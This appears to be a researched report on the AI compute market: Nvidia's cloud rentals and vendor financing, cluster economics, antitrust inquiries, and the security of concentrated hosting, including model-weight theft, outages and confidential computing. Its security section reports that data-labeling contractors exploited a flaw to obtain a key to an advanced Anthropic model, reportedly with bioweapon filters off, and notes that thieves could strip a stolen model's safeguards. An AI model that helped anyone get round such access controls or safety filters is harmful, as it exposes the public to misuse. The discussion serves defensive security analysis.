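Nvidia first offered DGX Cloud, which runs largely on rented capacity, to businesses such as banks and drug makers. The Decoder, citing the news site The Information, reports that Nvidia spent around $13 billion renting back its own chips from Amazon and other large cloud providers, and resold some capacity to customers including Amgen and ServiceNow. Demand was reportedly low, partly because Nvidia charged more than ordinary cloud providers.

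By the second half of 2025, Nvidia was using most of DGX Cloud for its own research, according to the insider account in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. Alexis Black Bjorlin, the Nvidia executive in charge, said the service was fully booked and would continue to expand. Both accounts can be true if Nvidia's own researchers made most of the bookings.

Nvidia has continued to rent chips since then. In May 2026, IREN announced a five-year, $3.4 billion contract to supply Nvidia with Blackwell GPUs in 60 megawatts of data center space in Texas. Revenue from the contract should start in 2027, according to COINTURK's *Iren 2026 ilk çeyrekte 247,8 milyon dolar zarar açıkladı* (2026). The deal also gave Nvidia the right to buy IREN shares. As the tenant, Nvidia will know far more about how these chips are used than it does about chips it has only sold.

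### What a cluster earns

A worked example shows how much a provider depends on the level of rents. The cluster has 512 GPUs, as in the earlier example of a training run, and the assumptions are round numbers rather than any company's accounts:

- The hardware costs $50,000 per GPU, including a share of the servers and network, or $25.6 million in total.
- Customers rent the GPUs for 85% of all hours, at $3 an hour.
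- Each GPU uses 1.5 kilowatts all year round, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.54 million a year.
- Space, staff and repairs cost another $2 million a year.
- The hardware lasts five years and is then worth nothing.
- A loan covers 90% of the purchase at 9% interest, and the provider repays it in five equal annual payments. Total interest comes to $6.6 million.

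Before loan payments, the cluster earns the following in a year:

512 × 8,760 hours × 0.85 × $3 − $2.54 million = $8.90 million

Over five years that is $44.5 million, which covers the hardware and interest and leaves $12.3 million. The next table shows the results at other rents, with everything else unchanged.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Rental income over five years | Profit or loss after all costs |
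|---|---|---|
| $4 throughout | $76.2 million | $31.4 million profit |
| $3 throughout | $57.2 million | $12.3 million profit |
| $3 for three years, then $1.50 | $45.7 million | $0.9 million profit |
| $3 at first, falling 20% each year | $38.4 million | $6.4 million loss |
| $2 throughout | $38.1 million | $6.7 million loss |

A fall in rent from $3 to $2 turns a comfortable profit into a loss because most costs stay the same. The break-even rent is about $2.35. At $3, the provider breaks even if it rents out the GPUs 67% of the time. A long contract helps a lot, as in the third row, where rents halve only after the provider has collected three years of income at the old price.

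Once a provider has bought the machines, running one GPU for an hour uses only 12 cents of electricity. If demand collapsed, a provider with idle chips would gain from renting them out at almost any price above that. Rental prices could therefore fall a long way in a glut, even though few clusters would then earn back their cost.

By late 2026, however, rents for CoreWeave's older Ampere and Hopper chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The first Ampere data center chips date from 2020, so the five-year life in the example may be too short. A sixth year at $1.50 an hour would add about $3.2 million. But these rents reflect a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what the chips will earn once more capacity opens.

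Companies' own payback figures also need careful reading. Nebius reports an average payback period of 19 months for its recent contracts, but it calculates this from revenue, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). By that method, the example cluster, at $3 an hour, pays for itself in 27 months. Including running costs raises this to 35 months, and interest lengthens it further.

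The industry's accounts show the same pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million but had net interest costs of $846 million. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the shares fall, puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on the money it has invested at only 2% to 3%. Part of the problem is that CoreWeave is borrowing for data centers that aren't earning anything yet. It expects an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028.

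### Loans secured on chips

A provider rarely has enough cash to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, so it borrows against the chips and the contract to rent them out. Once a customer signs a take-or-pay contract, the provider uses it to get a delayed-draw term loan, which it can draw in stages as it builds. The customer's payments go toward repaying the loan. If the provider defaults, the lenders have a claim on the hardware and the income from the contract.

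The interest rate a provider pays to finance chips depends heavily on who will rent them. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion at 6.0% to buy chips for Microsoft, which has an excellent credit rating. It borrowed $2.4 billion at 9.0% for chips it will rent to customers without an investment-grade rating. On a loan of that size, the extra three percentage points cost $72 million in the first year. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer large, established customers over startups, even if the startups would pay slightly more rent.

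Customers increasingly finance providers by paying in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results, and one of IREN's customers agreed to pay 90% of the cost of its chips in advance. CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that prepayments on Nebius's new contracts more than covered the related capital spending, including data center construction. Prepayment reduces the provider's need to borrow, but a customer that has prepaid for years of computing could lose money if the provider fails.

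Chips are awkward collateral because a tenant is most likely to default or demand a lower price when computing is cheap, which is also when the chips would be worth less. Lenders therefore rely mainly on the tenant's contract, and a short contract leaves them more exposed to future rents. In the third quarter of 2026, when rents were rising, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first designed for shorter contracts.

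By then, investors had become nervous about CoreWeave's total debt of about $47 billion. The annual cost of insuring that debt against default rose above 11% of the amount insured, according to Hindustan Times' *CoreWeave shares jump 13% as Q3 revenue rises 168% to $3.7 billion* (2026). CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at the interest rates investors were then demanding, so its growth depends more on loans secured on chips and contracts.

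If such a loan failed, the lenders could end up with thousands of GPUs and no staff to run them. They would have to find another operator or a buyer, and US export rules would apply if that buyer wanted to move the chips abroad.

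## Does the chip maker's influence over cloud providers harm competition?

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly concluded that Nvidia harms competition among cloud providers, though the US Justice Department was investigating the company. Nvidia is in a position to harm competition because it supplies most of the world's new AI computing power, chooses who gets scarce chips and finances many of the companies that rent them out. But some of these practices also help small clouds compete with the hyperscalers, so the same practice can increase competition among clouds while reducing it among chip makers.

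### Concentration in chip supply

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 2,000. Squaring the market shares gives large companies more weight. US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

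Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists how much computing power five chip designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. The figures are in H100 equivalents, which convert a chip's peak 8-bit speed into a number of H100s.

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
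| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | about 4,820 |

Nvidia accounts for nearly 90% of the index. The index covers only one quarter and relies on peak speed, which is a rough measure, but no plausible correction would bring it near 1,800.

The result also depends on which chips count as alternatives. Google and Amazon have mostly put their chips in their own data centers, and Huawei sells mainly in China. A neocloud in Texas that wanted to buy hardware in late 2025 had little choice beyond Nvidia and AMD. Counting only those two, Nvidia's share was 93%, which gives an index of about 8,700. Tenants have more choice because they can rent Google's chips through its cloud.

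### Concentration in ownership

Ownership is much more spread out, although it has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta is included for its size but isn't a major cloud provider. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

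These figures give a rough index. If the other four companies split their 46% evenly, the five contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150 points. If one of the four had 25% and another 21%, the total would be about 1,700. The remaining 29% belongs to many owners and probably adds little. In both cases, the index is far below the one for chip supply.

Many of these chips are used by companies that don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 that rank OpenAI first, with 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and Google DeepMind second, with 1.6 million. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. A cloud provider that wants to fill a very large data center therefore has few potential customers,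 and they can bargain hard.

The largest buyers can also bargain with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google, and assumes that such customers pay less than average. Nvidia has a strong reason not to offend a customer as large as Microsoft. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for nearly all its hardware has no comparable leverage.

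### Who gets the chips first

Nvidia (2026) told investors in its quarterly report for the three months to July 26, 2026 that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints". A seller in that position can raise prices until demand falls, or it can hold prices down and choose its customers. Partner status reportedly helps a cloud provider get chosen.

At $3 per GPU-hour, a small provider with the 512-GPU cluster from the earlier example takes in about $950,000 a month. A three-month delay postpones nearly $2.9 million in rental income while the provider keeps paying for the building. The provider may also lose its tenant, because a company that needs to train a model soon will go to whoever has chips.

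Nvidia has good reason to favor some customers. Chips are no use in a data center without power, so it makes sense to serve customers that are ready to install them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favor neoclouds, which don't design competing chips. Favoring them gives tenants more clouds to choose from, even if it leaves those clouds dependent on one supplier. Favoritism becomes a competition problem when a provider's place in the queue depends on what else it buys.

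Payment terms instead favor large companies. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but some customers with investment-grade credit ratings get between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. A year's credit on $20 million of chips would be worth $1.8 million to a provider that borrows at 9%, but a provider paying that rate is unlikely to qualify.

### Networking and software in the same order

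Justice Department officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Groq is a startup that designs chips for running finished models. Nvidia licensed its technology and hired some of its leaders in December 2025.

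Such an offer could shut out a rival even without a discount or a written condition. If a provider believes that choosing another company's network will delay its GPUs by three months, the rival has to beat Nvidia's price by enough to make up for the wait. In the example, the provider would lose $2.9 million in rent during the delay, on a cluster that costs $25.6 million including the network. A switch supplier probably couldn't cut its price by that much.

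Customers can have a good reason to buy everything from one company. As Nvidia's debugging cases showed, one wrong network setting can slow a whole cluster, so a tested combination is worth paying for. The legal question is whether customers choose the package because it works better or because they would lose access to chips if they refused it.

Nvidia's software acquisitions raise a similar worry. It has bought Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. It has also agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, and expects that deal to close in the first half of 2027. If these products came to work better with Nvidia's chips than with others, cloud providers would find it harder to switch. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open, and says Hugging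 Face will continue to work with other companies' chips and clouds.

### Buyers of rival chips

In September 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* described claims that Nvidia directly pressured customers who also used other companies' AI chips by delaying their orders. Officials were also examining whether Nvidia charged those customers more for networking. Nvidia denied all the allegations.

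These claims are hard for outsiders to assess. If a cloud provider receives a late delivery just after buying AMD chips, the delay might be punishment, or it might have the same cause as other customers' delays. Investigators would need to compare order and delivery dates for similar customers with and without rival chips. Nvidia has those records, and its customers have parts of them, but a neocloud waiting for its next shipment has little reason to complain in public.

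Nvidia itself has disclosed one restriction on rival chips. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to a total of $105 billion, for a data center campus that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. An OpenAI affiliate will rent about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there under 20-year leases. In exchange for the guarantees, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

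The guarantees take effect in nine phases as buildings open, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. They end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may take over a lease or have the landlord look for another tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse some of Nvidia's losses, but that may not help much if OpenAI is insolvent.

The deal closes a large amount of capacity to competitors. All of OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the campus would be more than twice as big. Still, OpenAI can use other companies' chips elsewhere, and a tenant that lacks a strong credit rating might not have been able to rent a site like this without help. Whether the deal harms competition depends on how much of the market such agreements eventually cover. One campus probably isn't enough to do so, but Nvidia also has an option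 to support about 3.8 gigawatts more there.

### Following the money to CoreWeave

At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed to invest another $25 billion. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of its fiscal year, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Several of the companies it invests in are also its customers.

CoreWeave is the best-known example. In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of its stock at $87.20 a share, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026). The companies said the money would speed up CoreWeave's plan to add more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and that CoreWeave would be among the first to install Nvidia's new products.

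How much of this money returns to Nvidia depends on how CoreWeave spends it. With the round numbers of the earlier example, the steps would be:

1. Nvidia pays CoreWeave $2 billion and receives shares.
2. CoreWeave uses the cash as its own contribution to new clusters. If lenders provide 90% of the cost, it can buy $20 billion of equipment.
3. Much of that $20 billion goes to Nvidia, directly or through server makers.
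4. Tenants pay rent, which CoreWeave uses to repay the lenders.
5. Nvidia gains or loses on its shares, depending on how well CoreWeave does.

Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July, so products that it sells for $2 billion cost it about $500 million to make. If CoreWeave spent only the $2 billion that Nvidia invested, and spent all of it on those products, Nvidia would have its cash back and $2 billion in shares, at a cost of about $500 million. This isn't a bargain while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold the same products to somebody else for cash. In a glut there would be no other buyer, and investing in customers would be a cheap way to keep sales up.

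Critics call such deals circular. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in one morning in July amid reports that it was considering support for an OpenAI data center, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The usual worry is about Nvidia's finances, because if AI demand weakened, it could lose sales, the value of its investments and money on its guarantees at once. The effect on competition depends more on which clouds receive this support and what they have to buy in return.

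### What a purchase promise is worth

Nvidia has committed $36 billion to renting capacity from AI clouds. These commitments typically last six years and cover only capacity the clouds can't sell to others, so Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers rent it. A cloud can also take capacity back without Nvidia's consent if another customer will pay more.

The example cluster shows the effect if outside customers rent only 60% of its hours, at $3, and Nvidia takes the rest at $2. The $2 price is invented.

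| Per year | Without the promise | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from outside customers | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |
| Rent from Nvidia | none | $3.6 million |
| Running costs, hardware and interest | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Result | $0.9 million loss | $2.7 million profit |

The promise could be valuable even if the cloud never used it, because lenders would count on Nvidia's credit. If it cut the rate on the example cluster's loan from 9% to the 6% that IREN pays on Microsoft's chips, interest over five years would fall from $6.6 million to $4.3 million. At the 85% occupancy used earlier, the break-even rent would fall by about 12 cents per GPU-hour. Nvidia decides which clouds get the promise, and a cloud without it would have to make up that difference some other way.

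Nvidia's promises to rent idle chips from cloud providers could hurt customers in a glut, when unused capacity would normally push rents down. A provider that can rent its idle chips to Nvidia for $2 has no reason to accept $1.50 from anyone else. Enough of these promises could keep rents up, unless Nvidia rented the capacity out again cheaply.

Nvidia may offer fewer such deals in future. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, said Nvidia would be far more selective about financing the industry, according to Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia*. Being more selective would reduce Nvidia's financial risk but give each cloud provider it chose a bigger advantage over the rest.

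### What the authorities have done

Officials have mostly asked questions. The entries for France, the EU and China are based on Nvidia's own account in its August 2026 filing.

| Authority | Subject | Stage | Finding against Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Sales practices, investments and acquisitions | Investigation, with no lawsuit announced | No |
| US Justice Department | Whether the Groq deal was meant to avoid merger review | Formal demand for information | No |
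| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Questions about a deal that hasn't closed | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers | Staff report, January 2025 | No |
| French Competition Authority | Whether gaming and data center GPUs are separate products | Inquiry | No |
| European Union | Sales, allocation of supply, investments and partnerships | Requests for information | No |
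| China's market regulator | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding, September 2025 | Preliminary only |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Accounting and disclosure | Early investigation, according to press reports | No |

The Justice Department's main investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. On November 12, the news site Semafor reported that it was focused on Nvidia and separate from criminal cases over chip exports, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. On December 6, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department publicly confirmed an investigation of Nvidia. UNN's *The United States is investigating Nvidia* (2026) reports that he said it did not concern likely crimes. He didn't say whether it was the antitrust investigation.

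The Groq case is about procedure, because large acquisitions normally trigger a government review, but licensing a startup's technology and hiring its leaders may not. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reports that the department could fine Nvidia if it finds fault, but probably wouldn't undo the deal. Groq still sells cloud services, which helps Nvidia argue that it didn't take over a competitor. Andrew Ferguson, who leads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026 that his agency was also examining such deals.

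The FTC's January 2025 report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff described how an AI developer may have to spend much of an investment on the investor's cloud. They warned that these partnerships could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds and could limit other developers' access to computing power. The report wasn't about Nvidia and didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, but it shows that hyperscalers were making circular deals before Nvidia's became so large.

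The French question is relevant to how the market is defined. A company's share usually looks larger in a narrowly defined market, as it did in the earlier calculation that left out chips a neocloud couldn't buy. Nvidia mentions the inquiry in its filing mainly because the answer could affect export controls on gaming products. It has also received broad requests for information from Britain and South Korea.

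China's regulator has come closest to a ruling, but its case has little to do with cloud providers. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox, China attached conditions to its approval. On September 15, 2025, the regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering Chinese customers weaker products than it sold elsewhere. Nvidia says US export controls required this. In August 2026, Nvidia still described the finding as preliminary and listed fines and limits on its networking business among the possible penalties.

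The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and doesn't enforce competition law. Its investigation of Nvidia is civil and in its early stages, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* notes that it may end without charges. Press reports link it to disclosures about Asia. In 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by where customers are headquartered instead of by billing address, which removed Singapore from its breakdown. International Business Times UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) says it is unclear whether the SEC is examining that change.

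The SEC case could still produce useful evidence about competition: if investigators look at the financing deals, they may learn which customers received support and on what terms. TechSpot describes an earlier memo in which Nvidia rejected comparisons with Enron, the energy company that hid its debts, and denied using special companies to hide debts of its own. In November 2026, Nvidia postponed its latest quarterly filing by some weeks while a board committee carried out a review.

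### More clouds and more kinds of chip

Nvidia's defenders can point to the growth of neoclouds. In the quarter to July 2026, 45% of its data center revenue came from outside the hyperscale group, up from 41% a year earlier. These sales grew by 138%, compared with 102% for sales to hyperscalers. Companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius could hardly compete without access to Nvidia's chips, and some might not have been able to fund their expansion without Nvidia's support.

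That 45% overstates the competition, however, because it includes factories and other businesses that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia also attributes part of the growth to hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds. Microsoft, for example, may sell the capacity it rents from IREN to its own customers. A customer comparing the two companies would then have fewer independent choices than a list of owners suggests.

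Nvidia's largest customers can also make their own chips. Google, the world's largest owner of AI computing power, gets around three quarters of it from its own processors, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* This makes Google fairly independent of Nvidia, but the other hyperscalers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. Amazon also designs chips, yet its cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Many cloud customers want Nvidia hardware, so even a provider with a good alternative has to offer it.

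These alternatives limit what Nvidia can demand from a hyperscaler, but they help a neocloud only indirectly. If Nvidia charged neoclouds too much, their tenants could move to Google's TPUs and Nvidia would lose sales. Google may also compete with Nvidia more directly as a chip supplier. Epoch AI reported in its April 2026 methodology that Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, was planning to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

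Other chip makers also finance cloud providers. In 2025, Google agreed to cover some of the neocloud Fluidstack's lease payments at data centers owned by TeraWulf, a former Bitcoin miner. AMD invested in TensorWave, a neocloud built on AMD chips. Vendor financing is therefore a normal way to compete, and a ban could hurt the challengers more than Nvidia, which has a large lead even without it.

But the effect of such a deal depends on the size of the company offering it. AMD shipped about 5% of new computing power at the end of 2025, so a cloud that it finances gives tenants an alternative they might not otherwise have. Nvidia already ships about two thirds of the computing power, so when it finances a site that may host only Nvidia hardware, it secures more of the market, and its rivals lose a potential customer for as long as the restriction lasts.

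## Is AI computing safer or more exposed when a few companies host it?

Concentration makes secrets easier to keep, but more users lose service when something fails. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power can afford specialist security teams and backup sites, and governments can supervise five companies more easily than five hundred. But one outage, break-in, bankruptcy or dishonest employee can affect many users.

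### What there is to lose

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some laboratories have kept weights on researchers' own computers. The speaker expected them to move the weights entirely into data centers, which would leave fewer places to guard but make each one more important.

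Customers also entrust these companies with their data, including prompts, answers and private documents. They also depend on the companies' computing capacity, which an outage can interrupt, an intruder can misuse and an insolvent provider may stop supplying.

Guarding data centers protects research ideas less than it protects model weights. The American research institute RAND wrote in a 2026 report that a developer can keep weights in one secure place, while algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

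### One host or several?

Suppose each company that hosts a model has a probability p of losing the weights to a thief in a given year. If these risks are independent, a developer that uses n hosts faces:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each host independently had a 2% chance of letting a model be stolen, the total chance of theft would be 5.9% with three hosts and 18.3% with ten. A thief needs only one copy, so a weak host can expose a model that a strong host protects. If a developer adds a host with a 5% risk to one with a 2% risk, its total risk rises to 6.9%.

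Spreading the work has the opposite effect on outages, because a developer with a working backup goes offline only if every host fails at once. A host that is down 0.1% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, while two such hosts with independent failures would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. Real hosts often share software, suppliers or a power grid, so the benefit is smaller. The backup also needs spare chips, and keeping 512 GPUs in reserve for a year costs about $13.5 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

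Commercial developers accept some of the extra theft risk. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Opus 4.6 model directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it presumably had to rely on several companies to protect the model.

### Large outages

An outage of Microsoft's email, meeting and office services began on November 12, 2026, and lasted about 24 hours. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes it to a hidden software defect, a surge of redirected traffic and gateway servers that were offline. The outage affected at least 74 countries and territories. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and the ratings firm Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The outage mainly affected office software, but Protos' *A bad week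 for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that it also broke connectors feeding OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

Other failures began with physical problems at data centers. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* describes how overheating at one data center in Virginia disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A much wider failure had started in the same Amazon region in 2025, which International Business Times covered in *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025*.

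| Date | Service | Duration | Reported cause | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Amazon, Virginia | Up to 15 hours | Failure of a database service | Over 1,000 companies |
| February 2026 | Microsoft Azure, West US | 20 hours 26 minutes | Power or cooling failure | One region |
| May 2026 | Amazon, Virginia | Over 5 hours for Coinbase | Overheating | One of the region's six zones |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Azure, West US 2 | 22 hours 6 minutes | Lightning-related voltage changes that affected cooling | Two zones |
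| November 2026 | Microsoft 365 | About 24 hours | Software defect and lost server capacity | At least 74 countries and territories |

Large clouds divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail separately. This let Amazon move traffic away from the overheated zone in May. The Azure failure later that month hit two zones at once, so the separation isn't complete. Separate zones also do little for a large training run, which usually needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place. At $3 per GPU-hour, leaving a cluster of 16,384 GPUs idle for 22 hours costs about $1.1 million in lost computing time.

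Major outages may be becoming more common. A tracker run by the company Control Plane recorded 62 at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the network company Cloudflare from January 2020 to early November 2026. Eighteen came in 2026, up from an average of about seven a year before that. Better tracking or the growth of these services might explain part of the rise.

In October 2026, a power problem at a Google data center in London affected 38 cloud services and disrupted Revolut's card payments across Europe. But concentration also makes cloud providers easier to supervise. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets technology rules for financial firms, lets supervisors examine suppliers they designate as critical. If banks used hundreds of small clouds, supervisors would struggle to examine them all.

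### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for measuring security. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
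| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which may be too high. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic describes a program that protects its stronger models against most non-state attackers. Like SL3, the program does not cover state attackers with novel methods, but it also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. That could presumably include some employees of a cloud provider.

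Anthropic lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Two terabytes of weights could leave in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would take more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, giving the security team far longer to notice the transfer.

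Despite these defenses, Anthropic said in the summer that no frontier AI developer could yet withstand the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security close to SL4 across the industry once models can automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons. But Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level if competitors don't.

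However, Anthropic has started to prepare. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centers because it was building more of its own.

The most ambitious plan would concentrate the weights even further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping weights in enclaves that each occupy a single building and have very low outgoing bandwidth. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. SL5 is meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and the task force behind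 the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Cloud providers have published less information that a customer could use to rate them on this scale. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in 2025. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among them, but their policies cover their own models, so a customer can't infer from them how well its model weights would be protected on a rented machine.

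### Keeping other tenants and the host out

Cloud providers have to keep customers apart by separating their networks and cleaning machines between customers. When NVIDIA rents capacity, it also allows at most one virtual machine on each GPU server, so two customers never share a server.

Encryption protects data on a drive or in transit, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it, and the host could in principle read it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor and GPU set up a protected area whose keys the host's software never holds, and they encrypt the traffic between them. Before sending any data, the tenant can use attestation to check that the protection is on.

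| Threat | Does confidential computing help? |
|---|---|
| The provider's staff try to read a tenant's memory through the host's software | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| An intruder takes over the host's software | Yes |
| Someone tampers physically with the chips | Not reliably |
| Someone uses a stolen password or access key | No |
| The provider loses power or shuts the machine down | No |

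An incident at Anthropic shows why access keys matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route in April 2026, the same day it learned of the problem, and nobody took model weights or customer data. Confidential computing wouldn't have stopped the contractors, because the system treated them as legitimate users.

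Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in current chips. The protection of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out a further gap when several GPUs are linked. The host runs the network between them, and a tenant can't yet verify all the software and settings that control it.

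### The price of confidentiality

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang ran a standard calculation on Nvidia's B300 chip at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from the encrypted link between the server's main processor and the GPU, where every crossing adds a fixed delay. This delay adds up when software sends many small commands.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) showed this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* with a small program that imitates a language model producing text. The program sent about 181 commands per step. Confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when they submitted the commands in a bundle.

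Asad and Grunseid found the same pattern when they tested real models on B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their throughput when running finished models, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Throughput fell 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. They didn't test training across several servers, which the largest models need.

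Yin and Wang found larger losses of 13% to 27% on the B300. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their tests. The relative loss also grows as chips get faster. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 calculated faster but the encrypted link didn't speed up.

At a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, a 3% loss raises the price of the same work to $3.09, and a 27% loss raises it to $4.11. A bank handling medical or financial records might accept either, but a startup with thin margins probably wouldn't accept the larger loss. Both pairs of researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs, so customers should test their own software. They may also need spare capacity for busy periods, because in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference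 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential mode was on.

### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

The public evidence suggests that neoclouds' security varies more than hyperscalers', but nobody seems to have compared the two groups systematically. SemiAnalysis found weaknesses when it probed neoclouds. According to the blogger's paraphrase, which doesn't name neoclouds, Anthropic warned in its August report that new computing power was arriving "across providers at uneven security maturity".

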